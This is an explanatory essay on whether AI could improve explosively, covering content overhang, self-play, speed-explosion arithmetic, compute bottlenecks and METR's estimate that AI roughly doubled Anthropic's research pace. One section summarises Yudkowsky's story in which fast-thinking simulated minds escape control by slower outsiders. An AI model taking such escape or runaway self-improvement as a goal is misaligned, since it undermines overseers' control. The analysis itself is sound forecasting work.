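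Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the way researchers scored the tests often caused this. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to score. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole sum right only 11% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each digit to 95% raises the score to 60%, so steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden jump in ability.

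Small networks, at least, also make real leaps in ability. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained networks on simple arithmetic and found that some memorised their examples early, then learned the general rule much later and abruptly. But a large model learns thousands of such skills at different times, so its overall ability can rise smoothly even if it learns each skill suddenly.

Models have also made sudden gains from training done after they read the human record. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME mathematics competition, while its predecessor, GPT-4o, solved 12%. The two had probably read much the same text. This comparison and Calderon and colleagues' results on recall suggest that models can hold a good deal of knowledge they cannot yet use, and that better training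 can quickly make it usable.

Cannell goes further in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He thinks humanity already had its great leap when language let people pass on what they learned. In his view this can happen only once, and AI systems trained on human writing are joining human culture, not repeating the leap. They could still go beyond that culture, since he expects them to think faster than people and to keep absorbing knowledge indefinitely.

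### Can a machine improve without new data?

A machine that had read everything might continue to improve by redesigning itself. Benthall's argument that better data has to come from outside implies that this would not take it far. He treats intelligence as largely a matter of prediction, and uses Bayes' rule to describe an ideal predictor:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*).

*H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. P(*H*) is how probable the hypothesis seemed before the data arrived, and P(*D* | *H*) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true.

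Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 70% of the time, and both seem equally likely at first. It lands heads seven times in ten tosses. That result is 2.28 times as probable with the weighted coin as with the fair one, so the probability that the coin is weighted rises to 2.28/3.28, or about 70%. A faster or cleverer machine would get the same answer from those ten tosses. If the coin lands heads 70 times in a hundred, the odds that it is weighted rise to about 3,700 to one, but getting that evidence requires 90 more tosses.

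Benthall argues that a machine can't improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, because they are by definition what it believed before it saw any data. More data doesn't always help. If someone reports only the coin tosses that land heads, a machine that takes the reports at face value will grow more confident in a wrong estimate of how often the coin lands heads.

This argument doesn't rule out a content overhang, because text that a machine hasn't read is new data. Benthall lists the difficulty of getting data as unknown, since it depends on the machine's surroundings. Unread text makes new data easy to get for a while, but after that the machine needs other sources.

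The coin example is also unusually simple, because with only two hypotheses anyone can do the calculation perfectly. Most real problems have far too many hypotheses to check, so the data may already contain an answer that no one has found.

### Old ciphers

Someone can have all the data needed to read a historical cipher and still fail to read it. In the simplest kind of cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about one, so each letter of the message provides about 3.7 bits for ruling out wrong keys. After about 88/3.7 ≈ 24 letters, usually only one key still produces sensible English, so a longer message contains enough information to identify the key.

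Generals and diplomats often used harder systems, in which hundreds of numbers stood for letters, syllables, names or nothing. To break one, a codebreaker guesses what a few numbers mean, checks whether the guesses make sense everywhere those numbers appear, and revises them. It helps to know the period's spelling and who was writing to whom about what.

In 2023 George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo published their decipherment of more than fifty letters by Mary, Queen of Scots. The letters were in the French national library, but nobody had known who wrote them. The codebreakers combined a computer search for the key with close study of the language.

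Language models have learned a lot about old languages and history from books, so they might become good at solving old ciphers. People who study ciphers could see this as a sudden jump, even if the models had improved only gradually. If many of the unsolved ciphers are about equally hard, a model that is only somewhat better than the last might solve them all at about the same time. The same might happen with other groups of unsolved problems where a solver can check the answer without an experiment.

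### Connections nobody has made

The evidence for some discoveries is split between publications that no one has read together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described the best-known example in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One set of medical papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and their platelets, the cells that form clots, stuck together too easily. Another set reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson, who wasn't a doctor, put their findings together and suggested that fish oil might help.

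In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. Fish oil increased the time that patients with no underlying disease could tolerate cold before an attack, but it did not clearly help those whose Raynaud's resulted from another illness. Swanson had reached a good hypothesis by reading, but he couldn't have learned that way which patients would benefit.

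Nobody knows how many such connections remain. Training on both sets of papers may not reveal one, because models often fail to combine facts from separate documents unless they write out the steps, so their owners would have to make them search. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million pieces of knowledge can be paired in about a trillion ways. One H100 can produce 7,200 tokens a second when serving many users at once. At that rate, 10,000 H100s could write 50 tokens about every pair in about eight days.

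Sorting the results would be much harder. Suppose there are a trillion pairs and one in a million leads to a useful discovery, giving a million discoveries in total. If the model recognised all of these but wrongly approved 1% of the other pairs, it would also produce ten billion false leads, and only about one suggestion in ten thousand would be useful. For half of its suggestions to be right, it could wrongly approve only about one pair in a million. Mathematicians can check many suggestions on paper, but in medicine each one may need a trial.

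Sometimes the connection is between a question and its published answer. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had found a solution to problem 339, which the site listed as open although mathematicians had solved it about twenty years earlier. An OpenAI executive then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The executive deleted the announcement after Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

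The searches were still useful, because a mathematician might need days to find a solution that is in another language, uses different terms or appears as a side remark in a paper about something else. It can also be hard to distinguish finding an existing solution from producing a new one. In January 2026, AI systems proved Erdős problem 728 with little human help, and nobody found an earlier proof. But the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people had already proved similar results by similar methods.

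### What is still unread

Developers have not trained models on everything people have written. Paper archives, company files and private messages together hold far more text than a typical training set, but most of it would add little to a model's general ability. Someone who has read ten thousand business emails does not learn much about business from the next ten thousand. Laboratory notebooks and hospital records would probably be more useful per page, because they include the failed experiments and ordinary outcomes that researchers seldom publish.

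A few archives are unread because nobody has been able to open them. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon, which fall apart if anyone unrolls them. In 2023, entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge trained neural networks to detect ink in X-ray scans of one closed scroll. By early 2024 they had recovered more than 2,000 characters of a work of philosophy, about 5% of the scroll's text. Historians may learn a great deal from the remaining text at Herculaneum, but there is too little of it to change what a language model can do.

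### A machine that learns faster

A system that learns better than current models could gain much more from the text they have already read. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described such a system in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He noted that people know far less than language models and make up for it by continuing to learn. The Decoder quotes him comparing the system to "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", and it would learn particular jobs by doing them. He expects building such a system to require new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he considers the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks a new age of research begins in 2026.

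An adolescent can follow a textbook after taking in about 133 million tokens of language, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a training set. A machine that needed no more than that could reach human-level understanding with almost the entire record still unread. The reading group's objection would not apply to such a machine, because it assumes that a machine must read most of the internet to learn to read well.

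How fast the machine could learn would depend on what made its learning efficient. A cluster that processes 1.9 million tokens a second could read 133 million tokens in 70 seconds, but only by reading many passages at once. People may learn efficiently because they use each thing they learn to understand the next. If the machine learned the same way and had to update its weights after every thousand tokens, it would need 133,000 updates in sequence. These would take about six days at the four seconds per update estimated earlier for a present-day training run, or eight minutes at the theoretical minimum of 3.6 milliseconds for a network with a hundred layers.

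The machine's memory would also have to improve, because present networks can store only a little of their training set. To remember most of what it read, it would need a much larger network, or would have to keep the text and look things up.

Developers would probably give a digital mind all the text they had from the beginning, as they do now, because they would have little reason to let it mature first and read later. Any leap would therefore happen during training, before anyone used the finished model. Outsiders would notice a new model that was much better than the last. Other AI systems would already know most of what it had read, so the improvement would come from how well it understood and combined that knowledge.

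### Learning without the record

Machines have also passed human level without reading anything. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given only the rules of Go and started by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network on expert human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves and at first played better, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day.

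AlphaZero, which followed, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, then chooses a move, which is usually better than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself like this and records who won.
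4. Training adjusts the network so that it comes closer to the search program's choices and the actual result.

The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on about 5,000 chips. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence that design matters more than content, because it discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. The limit that Benthall describes also doesn't apply to games like Go. The rules fit in a short program, so a computer can generate as many games as needed and score each one perfectly. Cannell adds that a fairly small network can capture nearly everything there is to predict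 about Go, while predictions about the real world keep improving as networks get larger.

More complicated games give mixed evidence. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II began by imitating human players. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, though *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats it as another program that needed human data. The program's developers did hand-code some decisions, such as which items to buy.

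In mathematics, an AI can learn from human work and then improve further through practice. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a form a computer can check. It then generated about 100 million more by attempting problems and keeping the proofs that passed the check.

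Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect most future progress to come from this kind of practice. They argue that a machine trained only to imitate people will have trouble going beyond what people know. One trained on the writing of 300 years ago might have explained every physical problem with Newton's mechanics. To find something better, it would have had to make predictions, see them fail and try other ideas. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their forecast that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

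Developers already train language models this way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This is also the third stage of Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan, in which the machine has run out of things to read and has to do research. An agent can gain programming experience as fast as its programs run, but to learn whether a drug works, it has to wait to see how patients respond.

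## Does faster thinking make progress faster?

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that people would have spent thinking. The rest goes to building equipment, running experiments and waiting for results. AI research is a good test of how much this matters because its experiments run on computers. Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before, probably mainly because of help from AI. The published evidence does not show how much of that gain came from faster thinking.

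### The speed explosion

In the most dramatic version of the argument, fast minds design the computers that they themselves run on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the work, and each doubling takes them two years of their own time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on:

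2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After four years, the speed would be infinite. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same four years. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks human thought is unlikely to be near the physical limits.

The total is finite only because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which requires thinking to be the only thing that takes time. Chip companies also have to make and test their chips, and faster designers don't speed up the factory. If making and testing take six months of the original two years, ten doublings take about eight years instead of four, and no doubling ever takes less than six months. Speed would still grow enormously, but it would never become infinite.

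Each doubling must also take about the same amount of thought. If each takes *r* times as much thought as the last, the total becomes

2 / (1 − *r*/2) years,

provided that *r* is less than 2. When *r* is 1.5, the total is eight years. When *r* is 2, the problems get harder exactly as fast as the designers speed up, so every doubling takes two years. Above 2, progress slows down.

The new chips must also make the designers think faster. Clock speeds have risen little since about 2005, and chipmakers have used most of their extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Extra parallel capacity would let more designers run at once without speeding up any of them. Finally, the doublings have to stop somewhere. Heat and the distance signals must travel make a million-fold speedup over the brain very hard to achieve. Designers who started at human speed would reach that point after twenty doublings,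 about two minutes before the four years were up.

Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers received sealed computers from 2018. He did not expect them to improve chips ten times as fast, because computers do only part of an engineer's work; a speed explosion requires the engineers themselves to be programs.

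Chalmers traces the idea to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but that model increases the number of artificial scientists, not the speed of each one. Let *c* be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and *x* the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. If *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, then

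d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*.

The community grows by as many artificial scientists as the money buys, and computers get cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years. If the first year's spending buys the equivalent of a tenth of the human community, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 21 years.

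Solomonoff warned that infinities in scientific equations usually mean the equations no longer hold. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also expected that a machine that could read English would improve rapidly by using electronic databases, which was an early version of the content overhang idea.

### Amdahl's law applied to research

Amdahl's law applies to faster thinking as well as to extra processors. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

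1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes ten months, and eight of them are spent thinking. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode makes a model up to 14 times as fast. Researchers who thought 14 times as fast would do the thinking in about 17 days and finish the project in just under 2.6 months, or 3.9 times as fast. Even if they thought instantly, the other work would still take two months, so faster thinking can't make this project more than five times as fast.

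| Share of the project spent thinking | 14 times faster thinking | 1,000 times faster thinking | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 12.4 | 91 | 100 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the researchers do the same project in the same way. People who can think cheaply might instead plan more carefully and need fewer experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses an economic formula that allows for this:

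overall speedup = (*f* × *s*^(σ−1) + 1 − *f*)^(1/(σ−1)).

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.5, a 14-fold speedup in thinking makes the project that is 80% thinking 5.8 times as fast, and the ceiling on the project's speedup rises from 5-fold to 25-fold. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to *s*ᶠ, which gives an 8.3-fold gain with no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about fast minds is therefore about how far thought can replace experiments.

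### Do experiments set the pace?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks faster thinking can't do much to replace experiments. In a 2008 essay he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body works just by reading the existing scientific literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to do more experiments, and cells and patients don't respond any sooner when the experimenter thinks faster. If a drug trial follows patients for five years, and designing and analysing it takes another year, instant thinking would shorten the whole project from six years to five.

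Faster research would not speed up the whole economy in proportion either. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and development and 50% to investment in things like machinery and buildings. Much of that research also needs laboratories and equipment.

One reply to Kelly is that fast minds could choose better experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about ten years on average. Instead, a laboratory could give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, with each mixture containing every compound that has a 1 in that position. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the right compound's number has a 1 in that position, and otherwise it has a 0. The laboratory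 can test all ten mixtures at once, so the search takes one week, provided that mixing the compounds doesn't change their effects. Thinking can't eliminate that week, but it can show that the experiments need far less than ten years.

Fast minds could also replace some experiments with simulations. Vinge pointed out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected machines to extend this advantage. But a simulation is reliable only if somebody already knows enough about how the system behaves. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins without a laboratory, but its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had found by experiment over about fifty years.

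A third possibility is for fast minds to work in fields where experiments are quick or unnecessary. A mathematician needs none, and a programmer can test an idea in seconds. Fast minds would probably advance these fields first, and some of the results, such as better simulation software, would help researchers in slower fields.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) implies that thought can replace far more experiments than this. In the story, one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. The stars begin to flash, and people realise that they live in a computer simulation and that the flashes encode pictures of the world outside it. They spend the ten years between messages thinking. They work out the outside world's physics from very few pictures, then use what they learn to escape the control of its much slower inhabitants.

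Yudkowsky concludes that scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their data. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame.

A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7 million bits, enough to distinguish among far more theories than anyone could list, but only if the bits are relevant. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are less than one part in a billion. For an apple falling one metre, they are less than a nanometre, or a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. The video could therefore help an ideal reasoner think of general relativity but could not show that it was better than Newton's theory. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, since he did not say that general relativity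 would be the leading theory.

The history of general relativity partly supports both Yudkowsky and Kelly. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein explained the difference in 1915. Astronomers had the evidence for those 56 years, so faster thinkers might have saved most of that time. But Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists did not detect them directly until 2015, because they first had to build an instrument that could measure a change in length much smaller than a proton.

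### The slow-corporation thought experiment

AI research avoids part of Kelly's objection because it needs no cells or patients. It does need computing power, which takes time and money to expand. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how much faster researchers would achieve if they had no more computing power than today's researchers. They imagine three companies whose computers do the same total amount of work:

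| Company | Researchers | Time available to them | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Fewer than a normal company | One week | 500 million |
| Normal | Similar to a leading company today | One year | 10 million |
| Automated | A much larger number of AI systems | 50 years | 200,000 |

The automated company's researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years in one calendar year. To them, the company's ten million chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their real speed, which is like having 200,000 chips.

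The slow company would probably achieve very little. If an experiment takes a day, its staff see at most seven successive sets of results. Ten times as many researchers could try more ideas each day, but they would still get only seven rounds of results. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this company to do much worse than the normal one should expect the automated company to do much better. Since all three have the same total computing power, any difference in their progress must come from the researchers' time, number or ability.

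The comparison isn't quite fair to the slow company, because its computers have less time too. It can't complete a three-month training run in two days just by using fifty times as many chips. A fairer comparison would keep the normal company's chips running all year but let the staff work only about ten minutes a day. They could start long experiments and come back to the results, so they would achieve more than the company that closes after a week, but far less than full-time staff.

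A more serious problem is that a shortage of researchers can do more harm than a surplus does good. Suppose progress depends on labour and computing power according to

progress = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/computing power),

with both inputs equal to 1 at a normal company. If labour falls to a fiftieth, progress falls to about a twenty-fifth. If labour rises fiftyfold, progress doesn't even double. Someone could therefore expect the slow company to fail without expecting much from the automated one.

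Defenders of the thought experiment answer that this objection holds only if today's companies are at exactly the point where extra labour stops helping, which would be a coincidence. The computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and progress has continued throughout. Sceptics reply that the largest models have grown too. A company with a hundred times as much computing power can run no more full-size experiments than before if each one also needs a hundred times as much.

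### Could a shortage of computing power stop progress?

The answer depends on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that labour and computing power are substitutes (σ above 1), so a company with enough fast AI researchers could keep making progress without more chips. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, their estimates suggested that the two are complements (σ below 1), so a fixed supply of chips would eventually limit progress.

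The same records support both sides of the debate over the slow corporation. They cover only four companies and don't show what happens when researchers think fifty times as fast as people. The estimates are also based on human researchers, who may waste computing power that an AI with more time to think would save.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, to test their ideas and to train the final model. Any of these can run short. Faster thinking doesn't by itself increase the supply of chips for any of them, and it uses more computing power to run the researchers. A company could have enough chips to run a million AI researchers but too few to test their ideas without delay.

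### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that improvement could keep accelerating for long, even if machines took over research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most accounts of an intelligence explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence.

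Fast growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past world population figures, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. That month has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad also argues that some steps will hold up the rest, that hardware has physical limits, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it.

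Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out that the best chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially. This slower growth can still have dramatic consequences. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against them, while a player rated 1,000 points above should score 99.7%.

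The chip figures are also compatible with a speed explosion. An eighteen-fold fall in productivity over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. In the formula for the speed explosion, *r* is then 1.14, and the total time rises only from 4 years to about 4.7. This treats all the extra research as thinking, although much of the money paid for equipment. Still, progress can accelerate even as problems get harder, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and fast minds are one way to achieve that.

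Thorstad can reply that a few more doublings are not the same as sustained growth by factors of thousands. The histories of chips and drugs cannot settle this, because human researchers did nearly all the work in both.

### METR's estimate

METR has since measured whether AI is accelerating AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

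The main public measure in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The paper estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By the paper's account, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

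Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look too large, or its models may be less specialised for tests than its competitors'. METR settled on a factor of about two but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

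Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Its finding surprised some people who had expected AI to help less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt, who proposed the slow-corporation experiment, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

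METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if computing power strictly limited progress, extra labour could not have doubled the pace. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, or that some new methods may work only in models too large for present hardware. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is not public.

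### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version stated that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe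 but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the observed progress was enough.

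### How much of the gain comes from speed?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have risen only to about 1.2. METR calls this guess very uncertain. It also includes all the ways AI helps researchers, not just its speed.

Cotra estimates how much AI must help individual researchers to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power, so the algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic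 staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

She compares a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, because a team of ten people would not achieve ten times as much as one person. This comparison expresses the gain as speed, but it doesn't show that speed caused it. AI could produce the same gain by running many agents at once or by knowing things that researchers would otherwise have to learn.

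Kwa's July estimate is much lower than Cotra's. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding took half of their time before AI and σ is 1, their total output grew by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, since AI may speed up routine code more than important code. His estimate also assumes that AI helped only with coding, which partly explains the gap.

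Kwa's calculation also tests Amdahl's law. If researchers needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code they wrote. An eightfold increase means that they changed how they worked or that much of the new code has little value, and Kwa considers both possibilities. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

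People's own reports suggest that AI speeds up their work more than it raises the work's value. In a survey by METR (2026), people who used AI tools at work reported working three times as fast, at the median, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Reports of speed can also be wrong. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster on tasks where it had made them about 20% slower.

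Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the core of model training on its own, though they saw signs that this might change soon. People still have to do some of that work at human speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how people's share of the work shrinks as AI improves. Under Amdahl's law, if people must do 20% of the work, AI can make research at most five times as fast, but if a better model reduces their share to 10%, the limit rises to ten times. AI that can do more of the work can therefore speed up research even when making the same AI think faster no longer helps.
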